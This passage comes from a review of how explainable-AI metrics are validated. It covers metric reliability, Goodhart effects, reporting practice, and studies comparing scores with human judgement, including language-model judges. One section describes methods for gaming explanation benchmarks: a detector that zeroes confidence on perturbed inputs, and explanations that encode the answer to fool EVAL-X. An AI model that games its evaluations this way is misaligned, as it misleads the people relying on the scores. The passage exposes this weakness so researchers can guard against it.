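| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.97 | 0 | 0.31 |

For the average, 0.50 is a better reference point than 0, because an indicator that returns the same scores whatever the explanation gets 0.50, slightly more than faithfulness correlation. A realistic maximum is about 0.875, because only scores that do not move at all under harmless noise can get 1 in the first column. If the noise moves the scores up and down at random, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5.

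Faithfulness correlation kept an explainer's rank for an individual image only 33% of the time, no better than guessing among the three explainers. Much of the problem may come from its random choice of pixels to remove, which would matter less with more samples. Pixel flipping did much better, so not all fidelity indicators have this problem.

Maximum sensitivity has a very low value in one column for a different reason. When the network's weights changed drastically, its scores got worse in only 2% of cases, so the explanations mostly became more stable. But a ruined network can have very stable explanations, and a stability indicator should score them as stable, so MetaQuantus effectively penalises the indicator for not measuring fidelity.

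Hedström and colleagues also used the average to choose settings for faithfulness correlation. They tried three replacement values with four group sizes and found little difference among the 12 combinations. This does not contradict the manipulation experiment, because two settings can be equally repeatable and still give different explainers the best score. They also found that indicators of one property had more similar results in MetaQuantus than indicators of different properties. Similar results in this test show that indicators have similar strengths and weaknesses, but not that they give the same explainer the best score. Hedström and colleagues warn that a reliable indicator need not be valid.

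### Explainers built to maximise the indicator

Optimising for an indicator can be harmless. A program could try all 24 orders of the four medical inputs and return the one with the best removal score. For the risk score, it would return glucose, BMI, age and blood pressure, which is correct. Optimising causes problems when an explanation can score well without having the property the indicator is meant to measure. The same program could exaggerate glucose as badly as explanation C does without getting a worse removal score.

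Noise also inflates the score of an explainer chosen for scoring highest. If a developer tries 20 equally good versions, and their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.05, the highest-scoring version will score about 0.09 above its true level on average. Testing that version on new cases removes this inflation, but it doesn't correct for a weakness in the indicator that the developer has learned to exploit.

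Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed how large such a weakness can be. Using film reviews, they studied comprehensiveness, which measures how much a model's confidence falls when the most important words are removed. They trained a detector to recognise reviews with a tenth of their words missing, since these look different from ordinary ones. Their program ran the original model on reviews the detector classed as ordinary, but set the confidence in the original prediction to 0 when it detected that the most important words had been removed.

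| How the important words were chosen | Original score | Score with the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights inside the model | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| At random | 0.01 | 0.65 |

The predictions and explanations for ordinary reviews did not change, yet randomly chosen words now scored higher than any explainer had originally. The program's output does collapse when those words are removed, so it is arguably a different model, but this happens only for texts that nobody would submit in normal use. A company that supplies a hospital with both the model and the explainer could do the same. If no patient has a BMI input of exactly 0, the company could make the model return a risk of 0 for that value without changing any real patient's risk score. In the removal test, explanation B, which wrongly puts BMI first, would then have a mean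 output of 0, compared with 0.125 for explanation A.

Testing explanations with a separate model does not fully prevent explainers from scoring well by encoding the answer in the explanation. An explainer might, for instance, highlight a full stop whenever a review is positive and a comma whenever it is negative. EVAL-X, a set of indicators that uses a second model trained on texts with missing words, was meant to detect this, but Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the answer that got the best possible EVAL-X scores.

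*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) describes how a valid score can become unreliable when it is the only criterion on a leaderboard, even if nobody cheats. Researchers establish that the score reflects quality by studying one set of explainers. Later explainers, designed to raise the score, may differ so much from that set that the score no longer reflects quality, so researchers would have to test it again.

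### What a report of scores needs

*Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics* (Gipiškis and Kurasova, 2026) proposes a standard form for every study that introduces an indicator. The form covers which property the indicator measures, what it assumes, how sensitive it is to its settings, when it fails, how an explainer could game it, and which other indicators give conflicting results. The entry on gaming is especially useful because an indicator's developers seldom have a reason to raise the issue themselves.

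However, the form has no field for whether a high or a low score is good. This causes a problem in the completed example, which describes an explainer that games a removal test as getting a high score, while Wickstrøm and colleagues treat a low score as better. The form also describes the indicator rather than a particular set of results, so comparing explainers requires further information.

Researchers should first report the replacement value, the number of features removed at each step, the radius and type of noise, the normalisation, the similarity measure and the random seed. They should also repeat the evaluation with a few other settings they could just as easily have chosen, and show whether the best-scoring method changes.

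A comparison of explainers on the same cases should report the spread of the score differences for each case. Suppose two explainers have removal scores of 0.20 and 0.22 over 100 patients, each with a standard deviation of 0.10. From these figures alone, the gap of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.014 and could easily be due to chance. But some patients are harder to explain than others, which affects both explainers. If the difference for each patient has a standard deviation of only 0.03, the standard error is 0.003 and the gap is clear. Reporting the share of patients for whom each explainer scores better would also help a doctor judge how far the average applies to one case.

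Scoring a random explanation gives a baseline for the indicator on the data at hand. A harder baseline to beat is an explanation that ignores the model, such as an edge detector's output for images or, for patient records, the same ranking of inputs for every patient. If any of these scores as well as the real explainers, the indicator cannot support a claim that the explainers are faithful.

Each property needs at least two indicators that work differently, including at least one that was not used to develop the explainer. Their results should be reported separately, even when they conflict. Publishing the score of every case, as Klein and colleagues did with their 378,000 scores, lets readers recalculate the rankings and look for ties or missing values that an average would hide.

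## Whether the scores predict human judgement

A score can be repeatable and hard to game yet unrelated to what a doctor gets out of an explanation. Whether it is related depends on which human result researchers measure, and they use at least five. They ask people whether they like an explanation (satisfaction) or feel that they understand the model (stated understanding). In forward simulation, they test whether people can predict the model's output. They may also measure whether people make better decisions or show appropriate trust, which means following the model when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong.

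Any of these results can easily occur without the others. A doctor can like a false explanation. A doctor who understands a model well enough to predict every flag may treat patients no better, because the model adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. And a doctor can make good decisions by following a good model without understanding it.

A good fidelity score does not guarantee good forward simulation either. Suppose a doctor learns about the risk score from explanation B, which swaps glucose and BMI, or from explanation C, which exaggerates glucose. The doctor scales each contribution to a new patient's inputs, adds them up and predicts a flag if the total is 0.75 or more. All three patients have inputs of 1 for age and blood pressure.

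| New patient | True score | Prediction from B | Prediction from C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose 1.0, BMI 0.2 | 0.76, flagged | 0.60, wrong | 0.90, right |
| Glucose 0.4, BMI 1.0 | 0.70, not flagged | 0.82, wrong | 0.52, right |
| Glucose 0.6, BMI 1.0 | 0.80, flagged | 0.88, right | 0.68, wrong |

C leads to more correct predictions than B, although B had the better infidelity score when the test removed one input at a time. With more patients like the third one, B would lead to more correct predictions than C. The result of a forward-simulation test therefore depends on the test cases as well as on the explanation.

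Even two measures of decision quality can conflict. Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024), in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, had three professional fraud analysts review real online purchases, 500 for each kind of display. They counted correct decisions, but they also calculated the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions would cost the shop, since approving an expensive fraud does more damage than blocking a cheap sale. These are some of the results:

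| Display | Correct decisions | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's score only | 82.2% | 8.9% | 51.3 |
| Score and LIME | 83.2% | 11.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and Tree SHAP | 81.9% | 9.7% | 67.3 |
| Score and randomly chosen features | 82.7% | 9.0% | 56.3 |

LIME has the best accuracy but the worst monetary result. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the table is not evidence for or against LIME, but it shows how the ranking of explainers could depend on the outcome measured. In an earlier experiment with the same three analysts, Jesus and colleagues attributed a gain in accuracy to explanations. They used equal numbers of fraudulent and legitimate purchases and ignored the purchases' value.

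Real explanations made the analysts more confident. The share of decisions they felt sure about rose by more than ten percentage points compared with seeing the model's score alone. Their decisions got no better, however, so an explanation-quality score that perfectly predicted confidence would have been useless to the shop.

### Plausible but false explanations

Another problem with human ratings is that people can only compare an explanation with what they already believe. Suppose most doctors think BMI matters more than glucose for a disease, but the hospital's model gives more weight to glucose. The doctors will prefer B to A because B puts BMI first. A developer who tuned an explainer to please them would get one that reports B. The doctors would then never learn that the model weights the two factors differently than they do, which may be the most useful thing they could have learned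 from an explanation.

People do not reliably notice bad explanations. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants guessed the ages of people in photographs with help from a model. They rated how understandable and reasonable its heat maps were, giving good ones an average of 5.37 out of 7 and random ones 4.71. Most found the explanations reasonable even when the highlighted areas were obviously not on the face. Faulty explanations did not significantly reduce trust in the model's guesses, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a drop of up to about a year and a half in how closely participants followed the model.

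Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) argue in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* that almost any explanation will raise satisfaction compared with none, whatever its quality or correctness. If so, the usual user study, which compares a new explainer with no explanation, will almost always find higher satisfaction with the explainer. Comparing it with a bad explanation is a stricter test. Amarasinghe and colleagues did this with random features and with plainly irrelevant ones, such as the seconds in the purchase time. Analysts felt less confident with these and thought the information was poorer than with real explanations, but their decisions were about as good.

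The danger is greatest for people who can't check the answer themselves. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) sorted participants by whether they knew the answer to a problem, might work it out or could not solve it. Those who were unsure of their ability seemed most likely to accept a language model's wrong answer when they also saw a short explanation of where it came from. These people also need explanations most, because someone who knows the answer can judge the model without one.

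### How high a correlation can be

Suppose, then, that a researcher has chosen a human result and wants to know whether a score predicts it. Noise limits the answer before the experiment starts, by the same formula as for two indicators of one property. If human ratings have a reliability of 0.5 and the score has one of 0.8, the highest correlation one can expect to observe is

√(0.5 × 0.8) = 0.63

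even if the score and the ratings measure exactly the same thing. If their true correlation is 0.5, the expected result is only 0.32. Some published correlations that look disappointing may therefore hide a reasonable score behind noisy ratings.

More raters help. If *r* is the reliability of one person's rating, the average of *k* people's ratings has a reliability of

k · r / (1 + (k − 1) · r)

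If the average of five people's ratings has a reliability of 0.5, then *r* is 0.17. With 20 people, the reliability rises to 0.8, and the ceiling on the correlation rises from 0.63 to 0.80. Adding people reduces only the error from random differences between raters. If the doctors share a false belief about BMI, a larger panel will measure that belief more precisely.

When a study compares whole explainers, a high correlation between a score and human judgement may be due to chance. Three explainers can be ranked in six ways, so a score has a one in six chance of matching the human ranking perfectly by luck. With four explainers, the chance is one in 24. If a researcher tries eight unrelated scores on four explainers, there is a 29% chance that at least one will match perfectly. Studies that compare only three or four explainers therefore provide little evidence either way about whether a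 score predicts human judgement.

The explanations also have to differ enough in their scores. If every explainer in a study has nearly the same fidelity, people have almost no difference to respond to, and the correlation between fidelity and their judgements will be near zero even if fidelity matters a great deal.

### Setting the correctness directly

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by controlling the quality of the explanations. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, with 200 participants and a simulated AI whose decision rule the researchers knew. Each case was a curve of 200 points. Somewhere on it, a stretch of 30 points contained either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B), and the rest contained random peaks and valleys of similar size. A heat map showed which stretch the AI had used, but participants still had to look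 at the curve there to work out what mattered.

Baer and colleagues then shifted the highlighted stretch sideways so that 100, 85, 70 or 55% of it covered the right place. Each participant saw only one of these levels. After 20 practice cases with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decision in 20 more without it. Random guesses would be right half the time.

| Correctness | Average share predicted correctly | Standard deviation | Named the right pattern afterwards |
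|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 23.7 points | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17.9 points | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 13.1 points | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 12.5 points | 2 of 48 |

Accuracy was clearly lower at 70% than at 100% or 85%. The difference between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, with a confidence interval from a fall of 14.8 points to a rise of 1.7. Baer and colleagues found no further fall between 70% and 55%, and could rule out a fall of ten points or more. They read this as a threshold somewhere between 100% and 70%, below which more errors make no difference.

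A simpler reading is that people's performance declined steadily until it had almost no room left to fall. At 70% correctness, they were only 4.4 points above guessing, so a test to rule out a further fall of ten points was nearly certain to succeed unless the worst explanations made people do worse than guess. The successive falls of 6.6, 8.1 and 1.9 points look much like such a decline. An easier task, in which people still did well at 70% correctness, would be needed to tell a threshold from a floor effect.

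Either way, this is the best evidence that fidelity matters to people, because only the position of the highlighted stretch differed between the groups. But the connection is loose. The averages and standard deviations in the table imply a correlation of about 0.35 between correctness and individual accuracy, so correctness accounts for roughly 12% of the variation between participants. Much of the rest comes from differences between people. With perfect explanations, 23 of 51 participants got at least 16 of the 20 cases right, while many others stayed near chance. At 70% and 55% correctness, nobody got more than 15 right.

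The other human results did not closely follow accuracy. Of those 23 accurate participants, only 12 could name the pattern the AI used, while nine named a wrong one and two found none. With the worst explanations, when accuracy was close to guessing, 37% of participants still agreed that they understood the AI, compared with 59% with perfect explanations. Ratings of the explanations correlated with accuracy at 0.28 to 0.43 when the explanations were perfect, but mostly near zero otherwise. A researcher would therefore learn least from the ratings when the explanations were faulty.

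Real explainers make messier errors than the sideways shift used in this experiment. Nobody knows where those explainers would fall on the experiment's scale of correctness, since that depends on the fidelity measure. All the groups saw an explanation, so the results can't show whether a bad explanation is worse than none.

### Earlier comparisons of explainers

Most other studies test existing explainers and check whether those with higher scores also do better in human evaluations. Baer and colleagues summarise three such studies, all using images. Nguyen and colleagues (2021) found no relationship between computed scores and how well people and a model classified images together. Participants often succeeded with poor heat maps, presumably because they could recognise the objects without help. Colin and colleagues (2022) used forward simulation, in which people predict a model's output,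 and found no clear link between their performance and fidelity scores. On some data sets, people's predictions were worse with the more faithful explanations. Kares and colleagues compared three kinds of heat map on ImageNet photographs using ratings, objective tasks and computed scores, and found that which kind was best depended on the evaluation method.

These results are discouraging but hard to interpret. The explainers' fidelity scores were often close together, and differences in how cluttered their heat maps look could cancel any benefit from higher fidelity.

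In *Quality Metrics for Transparent Machine Learning*, Biessmann and Refiano (2021) had people and a neural network classify faces as happy or angry from only the pixels that an explainer ranked highest, increasing from 5% to 60% of the face. The 62 participants did best with guided backpropagation (an explainer based on the network's gradients), second best with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation, and worst with plain gradients. No explainer was consistently best for the network.

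They conclude that the automatic score does not represent what is useful to people. But the human ranking also has a weakness. The experiment measures how quickly the selected pixels become recognisable to a person, which is close to plausibility. An explainer that always revealed the mouth would help people recognise a smile, whether or not the network had looked at the mouth. So the disagreement between the two rankings doesn't show which one is wrong about the explanations.

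### Scores for counterfactuals

Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, compared individual explanations instead of explainers, which gives many more data points to correlate. They generated counterfactuals for models that predict whether a mushroom is poisonous, how obese a person is and whether a patient has heart disease, then selected 85 with varied scores. Each of 167 participants rated 12 of them on accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction, so each counterfactual received about 24 ratings.

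They calculated seven scores for each counterfactual. Sparsity is the number of features changed, and proximity is the total size of the change. For the patient who would avoid a flag if glucose were 0.4 instead of 1, these are 1 and 0.6. Four other scores measure how close the altered case is to real cases, how varied the changed features are, whether a second model agrees with the new prediction, and how much of the SHAP importance the changed features cover. The last, the trust score, compares the altered case's distance from real cases of its new class with its distance from those of other classes, and does not involve people.

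Over all 85 counterfactuals, only the trust score correlated significantly with the combined rating. Its correlation was 0.31 (95% interval roughly 0.10 to 0.49), which accounts for about 9% of the variation. The other six correlations were all below 0.1 in absolute value. These figures are low partly because they average over data sets that disagreed. The diversity of the changed features correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms and positively for obesity. Several scores had negative correlations for mushrooms, between −0.38 and −0.64, and several had positive ones for obesity, between 0.37 and 0.52. None was significant for heart disease.

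Liedeker and colleagues take this to mean that people wanted small changes for mushrooms and fuller explanations for obesity. But participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely yes") to 4 ("definitely no"), and the published averages seem to use that scale. If they did not reverse the ratings first, the preferences would be the opposite. Either way, the sign changes between data sets, so none of these scores can serve as a general substitute for ratings.

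They also tested whether several scores together predict ratings better than one. They tried all 127 combinations of the seven scores with five kinds of statistical model, and measured R² on counterfactuals left out of training. An R² below 0 means the model predicts worse than guessing the average rating. The average R² was −1.25 for linear models and −0.47 for random forests, the best of the five. For example, when predicting satisfaction with the heart disease counterfactuals, the best random forest reached an R² of 0.33 with three scores, and adding more made it worse.

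That 0.33 is the highest of 127 attempts on 25 counterfactuals, so some of it is luck. The failure of the larger combinations is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that has to learn the effects of seven scores from about 20 examples will usually do badly even when the scores contain useful information. Liedeker and colleagues calculated that their study could reliably detect only correlations of 0.5 or more within a data set. The results make it unlikely that any of these scores is a good substitute for asking people, but a moderate relationship could easily have gone undetected.

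### Eight kinds of Shapley value

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) kept the form of explanation fixed and compared eight versions of the Shapley value that differ in what replaces a missing feature. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 decisions about fraud, credit, income and health risks. They saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four largest attributions with a short written reason for each. After deciding, they stated their confidence and said whether the explanation was clear or confusing.

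The table combines the computed scores with the human results. An odds ratio of 0.57 for clarity means the odds of someone calling the explanation clear were 43% below average. The odds ratios for confidence are relative to giving people no explanation.

| What replaces a missing feature | Removal test (lower is better) | Insertion test (higher) | Average stability rank (lower) | Clarity, odds ratio | Confidence, odds ratio |
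|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.11 | 0.88 | 4.1 | 0.57 | 1.20 |
| The average value | 0.19 | 0.83 | 5.2 | 1.17 | 1.49 |
| Any value in its range | 0.15 | 0.76 | 2.8 | 0.79 | 1.02 |
| Values from real cases | 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.7 | 1.18 | 1.11 |
| Real values, each feature drawn separately | 0.16 | 0.75 | 3.5 | 1.52 | 1.20 |
| Values from similar cases | 0.16 | 0.77 | 4.7 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| Values that would change the prediction | 0.20 | 0.77 | 5.2 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
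| Values from cases with chosen outputs | 0.18 | 0.95 | 6.8 | 0.68 | 1.30 |

The version with the best removal score was the least clear. The version with the best insertion score, which measures how fast the model's confidence returns as features are added back, was the second least clear, and the most stable version was the third least clear. Across all eight versions, the rank correlation with clarity is about −0.4 for removal, −0.7 for insertion and 0.2 for stability. These results make it hard to believe that the scores are a good guide to clarity, but none of the correlations differs reliably from zero with so few versions, so they don't show that faithful explanations are confusing.

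Oliveira e Silva and colleagues ran a stronger test on individual cases, controlling for case difficulty and the person's experience. None of the usual scores was associated with higher clarity or confidence. Sparse explanations, which concentrate on a few features, were associated with lower confidence, although researchers often assume they are easier to read.

No version improved the accuracy of decisions, but the estimates were imprecise (odds ratios from 0.76 to 1.19, with standard errors of about 0.2), so a modest benefit is still possible. Several versions clearly raised confidence, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine.

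The scores used every attribution, but reviewers saw only four, which may have weakened the link between the scores and the reviewers' judgements. The fraud data had 54 features, so two explanations with the same top four could have looked identical on screen but had different stability scores. This is a fair test of the scores in practical use, where screens show only the top features. A score calculated from the four visible bars might have predicted the judgements better.

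### Where scores and people agree

Some studies find that the scores agree with human judgement, mostly when the explanations are very bad. Baer and colleagues describe three experiments with deliberately incorrect explanations. Morrison and colleagues found that such explanations made people, especially non-experts, worse at identifying birds. Spitzer and colleagues found the same for architectural styles, and people still did worse when they later worked without the model. Cabitza and colleagues reported a similar pattern with logic puzzles. A fidelity score that detected explanations this bad would protect people from harm. But these experiments compared correct explanations with incorrect ones, and two explainers in a benchmark usually differ by much less.

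Explanation fidelity only partly predicted user trust in *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019). Low-fidelity explanations reduced trust in a classifier of medium accuracy, while high-fidelity ones did not reduce it significantly. Adding an explanation lowered trust in a very accurate classifier and made no difference with a very inaccurate one. Explanations did not increase trust in any condition.

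Stradiotti and colleagues offer some evidence from individual ratings, using a system that withholds poorly explained predictions. They had five people who knew football rate each of 1,050 SHAP explanations of a model that estimates the chance of scoring from a shot. The system learned to predict the ratings from the attributions, a fidelity score and a consistency score. Given one well-rated and one badly rated explanation, it would pick the well-rated one 64% of the time, compared with 53% for the best alternative and 50% for guessing.

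This is better than chance but far from good enough to replace the raters, and Stradiotti and colleagues had already removed explanations on which the raters disagreed. The result also reflects the whole system, and the attributions themselves may account for most of its predictive power, since an explanation that gives the distance to goal the wrong sign looks wrong to anyone who knows football. People marked an average of 1.8 features as wrong in explanations with bad ratings, compared with 0.7 in the others.

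### Stability, consistency and waiting time

Most of this evidence concerns fidelity or the properties of counterfactuals. The Shapley comparison included stability, but in a way that gave it little chance to affect people's judgements. Stability and consistency are properties of several explanations, so people can respond to them only if they see several. A reviewer who sees one explanation per case cannot know that a slightly different case would have produced a different explanation.

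To test directly whether the scores predict human judgement, researchers could show a doctor the same patient on Monday and on Friday, with LIME ranking BMI as the second cause on Monday and age on Friday, and measure whether the doctor notices, trusts the model less or changes the treatment. For stability, they could show pairs of nearly identical patients and vary how much the explanations differ. Forward simulation would suit the stability test well, because participants would have to apply what they learned from one patient's explanation to the next patient. None of the studies above ran either test. Baer and colleagues suggest applying their method to robustness, which would mean setting stability at several levels, as they did with correctness.

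These studies also did not vary how long people waited for an explanation. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues deliberately made all eight versions equally fast. Amarasinghe and colleagues measured how long analysts took to decide. Tree SHAP added 16 seconds per decision compared with the model's score alone, perhaps partly because analysts saw Tree SHAP first and were still getting used to explanations. When reading an explanation takes that long, people will hardly notice if its calculation time falls from 200 milliseconds to 20. They might well notice a ten-second delay, but that is an untested guess.

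Bias detection is the exception, because in one of its forms the score already comes from people who try to notice a bias.

### Language models as judges

A language model might imitate human raters if computed scores miss what people value and people are expensive. In *XAI-Arena*, Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate explanations from five explainers on eight qualities, in the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with those of 48 people. That figure covers only four explanations, and much of it may come from agreement that explanations in general are clearer than they are useful for action, which doesn't help anyone choose between explanations. For single qualities the correlation ranged from 1.00 for simplicity to −0.89 for usefulness in deciding what to do, and with four explanations even 1.00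 could be luck. The faithfulness ratings are especially doubtful. GPT-5.4 could identify the explainer behind each explanation but could not run the model, and the choice of explainer accounted for about 87% of the variation in its ratings, so it may have been rating SHAP's reputation. Its faithfulness ratings correlated at 0.66 to 0.75 with three measures of stability, but at −0.13 with a removal test. Fleischhauer and colleagues note that the stability result may reflect the difference between SHAP and LIME. In *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) had better results with written explanations of image classifications. Their judge, a smaller OpenAI model, had the image and could check the claims against it. On 192 explanations, its ratings had a rank correlation above 0.60 with the average of three researchers on six of nine qualities.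 A language model therefore looks usable for screening large numbers of explanations for clarity or for claims that contradict the picture. It cannot replace a fidelity test, and since it learned from human writing, it probably shares the human weakness for plausible explanations.

### Whether the scores need to predict human judgement

Defenders of computed scores can reply that a fidelity test doesn't need to predict human judgement, because it checks something people can't see. A doctor can't tell from a bar chart whether the model really gave glucose a weight of 0.50. They could add that if fidelity scores agreed perfectly with human ratings, there would be no reason to calculate them. Similarly, patients can't taste whether a tablet contains the right dose, and nobody would reject a laboratory's measurement of the dose because it failed to predict which tablets patients preferred.

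This reply is largely right about fidelity. When doctors prefer B to A because they overestimate BMI, a correct score should differ from their rating. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also accept part of this, since they recommend the scores for finding faults in explanations but reject them as a measure of what helps people.

But the reply works only against studies of ratings. Forward simulation tests whether people learned something true about the model, not whether they like the explanation, and an explanation that reflects the model better ought to help with that. If it doesn't, either the score measures fidelity badly or people can't use the extra fidelity. The score could be at fault, since fidelity scores often contradict one another. Baer and colleagues avoided that problem by setting the correctness of the explanations themselves. They found that many participants couldn't use the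 extra fidelity, doing no better than chance even with perfect explanations.

The reply also doesn't apply to every indicator. Researchers prefer counterfactuals with few changes, and attributions with few large values, because they assume people find these easier to follow. A sparsity score doesn't measure a fact about the model that people might miss, so if it fails to predict what people find clear or useful, it has little justification left. Stability and consistency are partly justified without human judgement. If an explanation changes from one run to the next, something is wrong with the explainer whether or not anyone notices, but the claim that unstable explanations mislead doctors or reduce their trust needs evidence from doctors.

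Measuring the dose in a tablet is useful because other experiments have established which dose works. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked for the same order of work in 2017, with experiments on people first and computed proxies afterwards. For fidelity, the one controlled experiment so far used an artificial task. It found a benefit between 70% and 100% correctness but could not establish whether the last 15 percentage points matter. Many comparisons of explainers are decided by differences of less than 15 points.
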